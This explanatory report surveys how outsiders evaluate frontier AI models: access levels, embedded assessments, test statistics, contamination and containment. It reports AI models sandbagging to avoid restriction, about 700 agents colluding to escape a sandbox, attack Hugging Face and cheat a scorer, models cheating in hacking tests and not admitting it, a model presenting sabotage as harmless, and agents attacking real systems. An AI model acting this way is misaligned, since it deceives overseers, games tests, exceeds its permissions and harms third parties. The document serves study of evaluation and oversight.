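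The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must summarise existing research in an annual report. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel reviews other people's tests. It has a wider political base because it answers to the whole UN membership, and its mandate covers the opportunities of AI as well as the risks.

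### Standing, speed and evidence

An academy's procedure gives officials good reasons to trust its reports. The Defense Department paid for much of the biology study, but it could not edit the draft and saw the recommendations addressed to it only when everyone else did. The committee also included specialists in AI, infectious disease and biosecurity, who might each have missed something obvious to the others.

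Outside review improves a report's reasoning but is a poor check on the test results it cites. Reviewers judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in the draft but do not repeat the experiments. If a model scored high on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, a committee could cite the score in good faith and every reviewer could approve the report.

The most familiar complaint about academies is that they are slow, and the bacteriophage paper shows why. Their dependence on published evidence seems a more serious weakness, because a faster committee would still have it. The Academies decline work when the evidence is insufficient, which is a sound rule for a scientific body, but much of the evidence on frontier models exists and is secret. In October 2024, while the biology committee was still meeting, the White House told agencies to plan classified tests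 of whether advanced AI could add to chemical and biological threats, as the committee's report noted. The committee worked without classified information, so it could not have used the results of such tests.

The Academies' guidelines for reviewing reports provide for original data collection and classified information, though both may require extra checks. A committee could therefore examine a developer's unpublished results, or arrange its own tests, if the developer or a government gave it access.

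## How outside scientists get access to a model

Anyone who wants to test a frontier model before its release, whether for an academy, a university or a specialist evaluator, depends on the developer for access to the model, information about it, and enough time to use both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements. The separation is useful because a developer can grant one freely and restrict another. An evaluator who can inspect every part of a model for two days may learn less than one who can only send it questions for two months.

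### Access to the model

An evaluator without early access can test a model only after its public release, when any dangerous ability the tests reveal is already available to users. The released product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests can keep the evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable result.

With black-box access, the evaluator can send requests to the model and read its answers but cannot see its internals. The developer may supply only the version that users will get. It may also supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. An evaluator who has both versions can estimate the model's ability without safeguards and how much the safeguards reduce it. Some developers also reveal the model's chain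 of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Black-box access is enough for most red teaming, uplift studies and benchmarks.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picks one. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these numbers. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a dangerous question with a probability of 0.02. An evaluator who asks ten times and sees only the answers has an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of 10) of never seeing the right one, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with log-probabilities can get the 2% figure from a single attempt. This advantage is smaller if the model reasons at length first, because each run of reasoning can lead to a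 different probability.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and modify the whole model. The evaluator can read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and look for information that does not appear in its output. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the model would change the output, so the evaluator can use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to get an idea of what someone who stole its weights could make it do.

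### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help a novice rescue a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus. The evaluator has 100 questions with known answers, and specialists typically get 40 right. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The evaluator first tests the version meant for the public, which refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 4 of the other 10 right. The refusals are an encouraging sign that the safeguards work, but the evaluator learns almost nothing about what the model knows. The developer then supplies a helpful-only version, which attempts every question and gets 25 right. An evaluator who can see only the answers would naturally conclude that the model knows less than a specialist.

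Next, the developer reveals the chain of thought. For many of the questions it got wrong, the model wrote that this was probably a safety test and that a high score might lead the developer to restrict it, then chose an answer it had already ruled out. The evaluator now knows that the score of 25 is too low, but not by how much. With white-box access, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the correct answers to half of the questions and tests it on the other half. The model gets 35 of those 50 right. Fifty examples could hardly have taught it that much virology, so it probably already had most of the knowledge. The evaluator would still have to check that the two halves did not overlap, since the model might otherwise have learned some of the answers during fine-tuning.

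Parts of this example have already happened. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that wrote during evaluations that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes growing evidence that models already underperform deliberately (known as sandbagging) and cites work by OpenAI and Apollo on the model o3.

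Reading a model's chain of thought is one of the main ways to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, but this works only if the model writes its suspicion down. Apollo expects more capable models to get better at concealing it. This is a good reason to give outside scientists access to activations, although a method that finds signs of evaluation awareness in one model may not work in the next.

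More access can also correct results that are too alarming, as it did with METR's first time horizon for GPT-5.4.

### Information and time

Evaluators need to know how the developer trained the model, what safeguards it will have, and what the developer's own tests found. An evaluator who knows which tests the company has run can look for gaps in them. These details also help evaluators check published claims. If a company reports a low score on a weapons test, for example, an outsider needs to know whether the company tested the public version or one fine-tuned to score as high as possible. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have stable access to the same version of a model, because developers update their models often and nobody can repeat a test on a version that is no longer available.

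Evaluators also need to keep their tests private. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually see every question an outsider sends, and could contaminate the test by training the next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". One possible solution is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer where the test can be run on the model without either side showing its material to the other. Such tools exist but are still awkward to use at the scale of a frontier model. Secure enclaves, for example, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

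Time is often the scarcest of the three. In 2025, Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones for an unexpected ability, or to discover that a software fault caused a low score and start again. Charnock and colleagues describe longer assessments, of more than 20 working days, which require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release.

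### The EU Code and the three access levels

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories generally have to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators and give them "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not define what any of these means for a particular test.

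Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | The state of the art |
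| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test | More innovative |

The last column is the authors' unofficial interpretation of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. Oddly, it makes "best practice" the lowest level. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, summarises what signatories have to provide. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These examples are not a minimum, but a developer that offered only AL1 would fall well short of them, because gradients require white-box access. The institute also mentions money for computing, staff and engineering support, and says that signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission.

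The levels are useful shorthand, since "the evaluator had AL1 access" is much clearer than "the evaluator had early access". They are less reliable for deciding how much access to give. AL1 suits a minor update, but someone, usually the developer, has to decide that the update is minor before the outsiders have looked at it.

### Embedded assessments

Evaluators can get all the access described so far remotely, by sending requests to a model on the developer's computers. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, with access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the on-site inspections already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

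The case for embedding is that remote tests miss some of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But developers use models internally long before that, and a model could cause serious harm during this internal use, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and what it does when one misbehaves. An outsider who sends questions to a finished model cannot examine any of this. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded work, but the incident at OpenAI described below supports it.

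#### METR at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

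Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR announced the exercise. METR did not think any of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Rein wrote a 26-page report, which Anthropic received in full and some of his METR colleagues received in redacted form. METR published more detailed findings in May.

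The pilot shows that a developer can give an outsider this much access and get something useful from it, but one person working on part of a system for three weeks cannot establish that the rest is sound.

#### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The second engagement followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test of the final version would not have covered it.

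OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. It also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI had said that agents later compromised more of its own systems.

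The original plan allowed two days on site, which the team spent studying some of the agents' transcripts, the records of everything an agent did and wrote. OpenAI then invited the researchers back twice, bringing the total to six days between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, so the sample probably overstated how many agents took part. After the team pointed out that its data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.

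The extra data changed the report. The team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit it learned that this was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the team would probably have published the mistake.

The researchers also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI employees and received free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. METR valued this use at roughly $400,000. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported that METR thought such investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and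 search the training data for similar episodes. The team got the interviews and most of the transcripts. Without the main model, it could not recreate the situation to see whether the agents would do the same again.

METR published the report on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The team concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, whereas Fortune (2026) had described the motive as obtaining the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the assessment had informed its own analysis.

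### The September 2026 commitments

A few weeks after the METR report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He described them as a key way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also expressed support.

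Others soon tried to define what the promise should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on all frontier companies to take in several organisations with different expertise and let them describe publicly what access they had. Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed the stricter test that an evaluator should have the same access as an employee who assesses similar risks, or as a senior alignment researcher. (Alignment is the extent to which a model pursues the aims its developer intended.) The developer would grant any further request unless it gave a specific reason for refusing. On 22 September, OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

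On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo and METR, already had long experience of testing OpenAI's models. The other two were Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months |
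| Goodfire | The internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December |

Apollo Research and Transluce have been given much more access than outsiders normally get. Apollo can see versions of a model from different stages of training, some of the training data and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says that the organisation may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce will be able to read raw chains of thought and use at least one model that OpenAI has not released.

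The access still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

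OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised more. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but insisted that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. If so, it would be closer, in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, to supplementation than to a check on the company's claims.

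The clearest example of embedded work at Anthropic is still METR's pilot, which predates the commitment. In November, METR also published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. The report led some people to call for new regulation, and NPR cited it as an example of what outside evaluators had already contributed.

### Developers' concerns and the proposed remedies

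Theft of secrets is the most serious concern. Even log-probabilities can reveal the approximate size of a model, and full access to the internals could help someone steal it. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Even honest evaluators who assess several companies may carry what they learn at one to the next.

A developer can let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled connection without giving them a copy of the model. It can also vet them, issue accounts that expire, and record what they open. On-site work allows stronger physical controls, since evaluators can use the company's own computers and take nothing away. But evaluators on site are also more likely to see or overhear things unrelated to their task. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest separating them from unrelated work and agreeing cooling-off periods, during which an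 evaluator may not take certain other jobs. OpenAI's programme includes a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods. Such periods may strain a field with so few qualified people, because evaluators can't test another developer's model while they wait.

Companies also worry about legal exposure. An evaluator with wide access may discover wrongdoing, and a court could later demand the evaluator's notes. The two sides can agree beforehand on how to publish findings, what the company may redact and what to do if a court orders disclosure. These rules can protect trade secrets and personal data, but they should not keep an assessment from finding something embarrassing, because that possibility is part of the reason for having one.

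Outside access also takes up staff time. The nine OpenAI researchers who helped METR's team were still investigating the incident themselves. Standard contracts would shorten the negotiations, and a single liaison could handle requests, but neither would do much about the main problem, which is that the people best able to explain a system are usually the people busiest building it. Longer engagements may help, since evaluators who already know the company's systems need less explanation when something goes wrong.

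### From access to evidence

After the September commitments, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article on how to make sure the results of all this access are useful. The objection is that an evaluator can spend months inside a company, read thousands of documents and still be unable to say whether a model is safe.

In the OpenAI investigation, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read in six days. It gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained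 small entries that the original agents had falsified. More transcripts would not have solved any of these problems, though more time and more people would have helped.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes starting from a specific safety claim by the developer and trying to prove it true or false. Apollo is taking this approach at OpenAI, where it will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single clear case would refute this claim. Supporting it is much harder, because Apollo would have to show that its search would have found such a case if one existed.

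In its playbook, OpenAI similarly asks that evaluation reports state which claim a test was designed to check and give the evidence that the result is valid. A list of the systems an evaluator was allowed to see doesn't provide this information.

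## How a test is designed and what its numbers can show

An evaluator with excellent access can still run a poor test. The main ways of going wrong are easiest to follow in a harmless case. Suppose a newspaper prints a difficult cryptic crossword every Saturday and pays £1,000 to one reader, whose name the editor draws from among the correct entries. She fears that people who can't solve crosswords will enter with the help of a new AI model, and she asks an outside evaluator whether the model is good enough to ruin the competition. (The newspaper and all its figures are fictional.)

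### From a worry to a score

The evaluator begins by identifying the harm and the decision that depends on the test. Here the harm is that people with no skill at crosswords win the prize. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's national institute for AI evaluation advises testers with limited time to work out which decision they will inform and what results would change the next step. The editor decides to end the prize if the model can finish more than half of new puzzles. She should set that threshold before the test, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to accept the score.

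The evaluator then needs tasks that represent the harm. An entrant has to complete a whole grid, where one wrong answer spoils the entry and the letters of one answer help with the next. Five hundred separate clues would be quick to mark, but the score could be too high or too low. The evaluator therefore chooses 20 complete puzzles and counts a success only if every square is right.

The form of a question can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test in which models troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave the same models a harder version that asked them to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored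 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement, perhaps because the easier version had reached its ceiling.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, can change a score even more. The newspaper's model finishes 15 grids in 100 attempts when it is simply asked to solve the crossword. It finishes 60 when the evaluator also gives it a dictionary, a program that checks whether crossing letters agree, and an instruction to recheck doubtful answers. From the first score alone, the editor would have concluded that her prize was safe. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The study cites work by METR in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on some tasks for AI agents.

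The evaluator should put as much effort into getting the system to perform well as the people the editor is worried about would. Any reader can get a dictionary, so the system should have one during the test. A test of whether a system helps with weapons has to allow for people with more money and patience. In both cases, the evaluator should develop the instructions on separate problems, because tuning them to the test items, such as the 20 puzzles here, would inflate the score.

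A score of 60% also needs a comparison. Few ordinary readers could finish one of these crosswords, while a champion might finish all 20, so the meaning of "better than humans" depends on which humans are tested. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that meaningful comparisons between people and AI require more rigorous and transparent human baselines. Our evaluator recruits 20 regular solvers and gives each a different puzzle, a dictionary and an hour, and ten of them finish.

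A program can grade a crossword by comparing the grid with the printed solution. Grading is harder if the model must also explain its answers, because an evaluator then has to judge the explanations. Two people can mark them separately, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one, and report how often they agree. Many evaluators now use another model as the marker. This saves a great deal of time, but someone still has to compare a sample of its marks with marks given by people.

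### The arithmetic

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator gives the model each of the 20 grid puzzles five times. The model completes the grid in 60 of the 100 attempts.

If the 100 runs were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 0.049. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 10 percentage points here. The model's true success rate on puzzles of this kind would probably lie between 50% and 70%, a range that barely excludes the editor's threshold.

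But the runs are not independent. If the model understands the setter's tricks in one puzzle, it will tend to finish that puzzle on most attempts, and if it doesn't, all five attempts may fail. Statisticians measure this with a within-task correlation, which is 0 when attempts at the same puzzle are no more alike than attempts at different ones and 1 when they always come out the same. Suppose it is 0.5. The design effect, the factor by which the clustering reduces the information in the sample, is

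1 + (attempts per puzzle − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The 100 runs then give only about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 17 points either way, from 43% to 77%. The editor therefore doesn't know whether the model can finish more than half of new puzzles.

Running the same 20 puzzles again would hardly help. Even 100 attempts at each, 2,000 in all, would give an effective sample of just under 40, while 100 different puzzles tried once each would give an effective sample of 100. Good new tasks are expensive to write and computer time is often cheaper, so evaluators are always tempted to repeat the tasks they already have.

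AISI used 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, to compare open-weight models with closed ones. By the same calculation, those 350 attempts would be equivalent to about 117 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a standard error of around 2–3% for its scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That means an interval of roughly 4 to 6 points either way, so a three-point lead on such a benchmark may be noise.

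The human baseline also has a margin of error. If 10 of 20 solvers succeed, their success rate is 50%, give or take 22 points. If the model scores 60%, the evaluator therefore cannot conclude that it is better or worse than regular solvers.

Reports should also state whether a score is an average or counts the best of several attempts. A model with a 20% chance of finishing a puzzle has a 67% chance of finishing it at least once in five tries. The average is the right figure for someone who gets one try or cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The best-of-several score is more relevant to hacking, because a hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again.

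Tests of safeguards raise a different problem, because the evaluator may see no failures. Suppose the newspaper's own chatbot should refuse to solve the prize crossword before the deadline. The evaluator sends 300 requests and it refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 40,000 requests a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 400 readers with a solution.

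Even this bound holds only if the 300 requests resemble those the system will receive in use. People who want to defeat a safeguard look for unusual requests and share whatever works, so a test with no failures on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the safeguard will withstand unusual ones.

### From score to risk

Suppose a larger test shows that the model finishes 60% of new puzzles, give or take three points. The editor still doesn't know how many readers will use it to cheat. If a website already publishes the solution every Saturday afternoon, the model adds little to the danger. If almost nobody would cheat for a small chance of £1,000, the editor may be able to keep the prize even if the model solves every puzzle. The test measures only how well the model solves puzzles, so the editor needs other evidence to judge the risk to the prize.

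Evaluators of dangerous abilities often choose tasks that are easier than the harm itself. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs to do much more than answer questions about laboratory methods, so a model that answers them badly probably can't help much. A low score is therefore reassuring, provided the evaluators got the model to perform near its best, but a high score may mean that the model is dangerous or only that the questions were too easy. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and evaluators lose a quick way to rule out harm. They then have to run slower, more realistic studies or accept that they don't know whether the model is dangerous.

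### What a report has to include

Readers can judge a score only if the tester publishes the details behind it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under its 28 criteria, a report should explain the threat and the tasks, who or what graded the answers, how the testers elicited the model's ability, how many runs they made and how uncertain the score is. It should also describe the human baseline, or explain why there is none, and state what results would have changed the conclusion.

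Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. None of the reports gave an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. For its best-documented benchmark, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met five of 19.

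The omissions change what a reader can conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the new model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. (The experts took a harder version of one of these tests, which makes the model look better by comparison.) Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so an outsider can't tell whether they test factual recall or planning.

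All three authors had also helped write the standard, but they sent their gradings to the companies for comment and acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They looked at only three reports, which were among the most detailed of their time, and had the impression that reporting had improved over the years. The results are well over a year old and do not describe the companies' current reports.

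A complete report can also describe a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for documenting published results, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer offers a high score for completeness as evidence that its testing was rigorous. Some details are dangerous to publish, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

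### Contamination and hidden questions

The newspaper prints each solution a week after the puzzle, and enthusiasts explain every clue on their blogs, so old crosswords are probably in the model's training data. The evaluator can avoid this contamination by paying the setter for 20 new crosswords.

A model can find the answers to a test while taking it. NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, calls this solution contamination and points out that it can affect even tasks written after a model's release. A model with internet access may look up how someone solved the problem in real life. It may also find the answer in the test environment. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the recorded history of the code could reveal the fix.

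In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests AI models on hidden data. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learn how leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST acts as a neutral host, keeps the data in a closed environment and scores every model the same way. It plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score.

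AITE began with results from one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The evaluation period started in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks but will accept very few additional tests and models in the first phase. Participation is voluntary. Results for every submitted system go on the programme's website with the submitting organisation's name, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, so participants cannot keep poor results private. None of the three initial tasks measures a dangerous ability or a safeguard. The useful part for outside testers of frontier models is the arrangement in which the owners of the questions and the model both give their material to a third party.

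When test questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are sensible. Secrecy can also become less effective over time, because a developer that submits version after version can learn from the scores which changes help, without seeing the questions. SecureBio, which runs private biological tests for developers, tries to limit this by reporting only overall summary statistics, so that a company cannot find out which tasks its model failed and train for them. It also withholds solutions and forbids companies to train on any part of its tests.

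### Cheating

A model can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules. Suppose that in 12 of the 60 successful crossword runs, the model found the solution online, which was banned. Counting those runs as successes gives a score of 60%, counting them as failures gives 48%, and leaving them out gives 48 out of 88, or 55%. The editor's threshold was 50%, so her decision depends on how those runs are counted, which many readers of the report would never notice. The evaluator should probably publish all three figures.

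As NIST explains, an AI agent that can write and run programs can act very flexibly on its environment, so it has many opportunities to pass a test in ways the designers didn't intend.

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own hacking tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises in simulated environments. Each task had a defined scope and rules, and AISI counted it as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke the rules to reach the flag by a shortcut. None of the prompts encouraged cheating. Another language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where AISI had it, and flagged cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed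 some cases.

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates below come from *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), which reports 475 runs per model. The intervals come from the formula used for the crosswords.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | 95% interval if the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ± 3.1 points |
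| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ± 3.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ± 2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ± 2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ± 2.4 points |

The order of neighbouring models means little, since their intervals overlap. If the runs were repeated attempts at a smaller set of tasks, with the same design effect of 3 as in the crossword test, even the gap between the top and bottom of the table would be in doubt. Comparing the models task by task could recover some of the lost precision. The finding that all five attempted to cheat doesn't depend on their order or the size of the gaps between them.

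The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the scoring software for the answer. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a good deal. The figures include failed attempts to cheat. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published result.

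AISI tried two quicker ways to detect cheating, and neither was reliable. When its researchers asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading the chain of thought also missed cases, because models often cheated without writing anything about it. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then did it. The remaining option is to read through what the model did, but an evaluator with a week before release may not have time. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

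### Evaluation awareness

Cheating usually makes a score too high, whereas a model that detects a test of its abilities may hold back and score too low. Evaluation awareness also affects tests of behaviour, in which a model may act better than it would in ordinary use. The 300 requests to the newspaper's chatbot might all have arrived in the same format within a few minutes, a pattern real readers would not produce. The chatbot might detect a test from that pattern, yet give the answer at once to a reader who mentions that she and her grandmother are stuck on 14 across.

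One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, to simulate a coding agent working in an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in the simulation than in Petri. AISI also checked whether models could tell the simulated sessions from real ones in which its staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It then ran summaries of the staff's real tasks through the simulation. This helps evaluators separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings, so they know which to fix.

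Counting how often a model mentions a test is an imperfect measure, because a model's written reasoning, actions and account of those actions can differ. In another study, AISI looked at runs in which a model continued sabotage that it had already reasoned about. Claude Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless in 65% of these runs, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI did not know why, and it named evaluation awareness as an important limitation of the results.

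### Why tests need containment

In 2026, several models mistook real systems for part of a test. This mistake carries little danger in a crossword test, but a hacking test measures the ability to break into computers, so an agent that leaves the test environment can do real damage.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. One cause was that Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name matched a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, yet in a handful of runs the models attacked the real domain.

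They could do so because the test environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. (In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet.)

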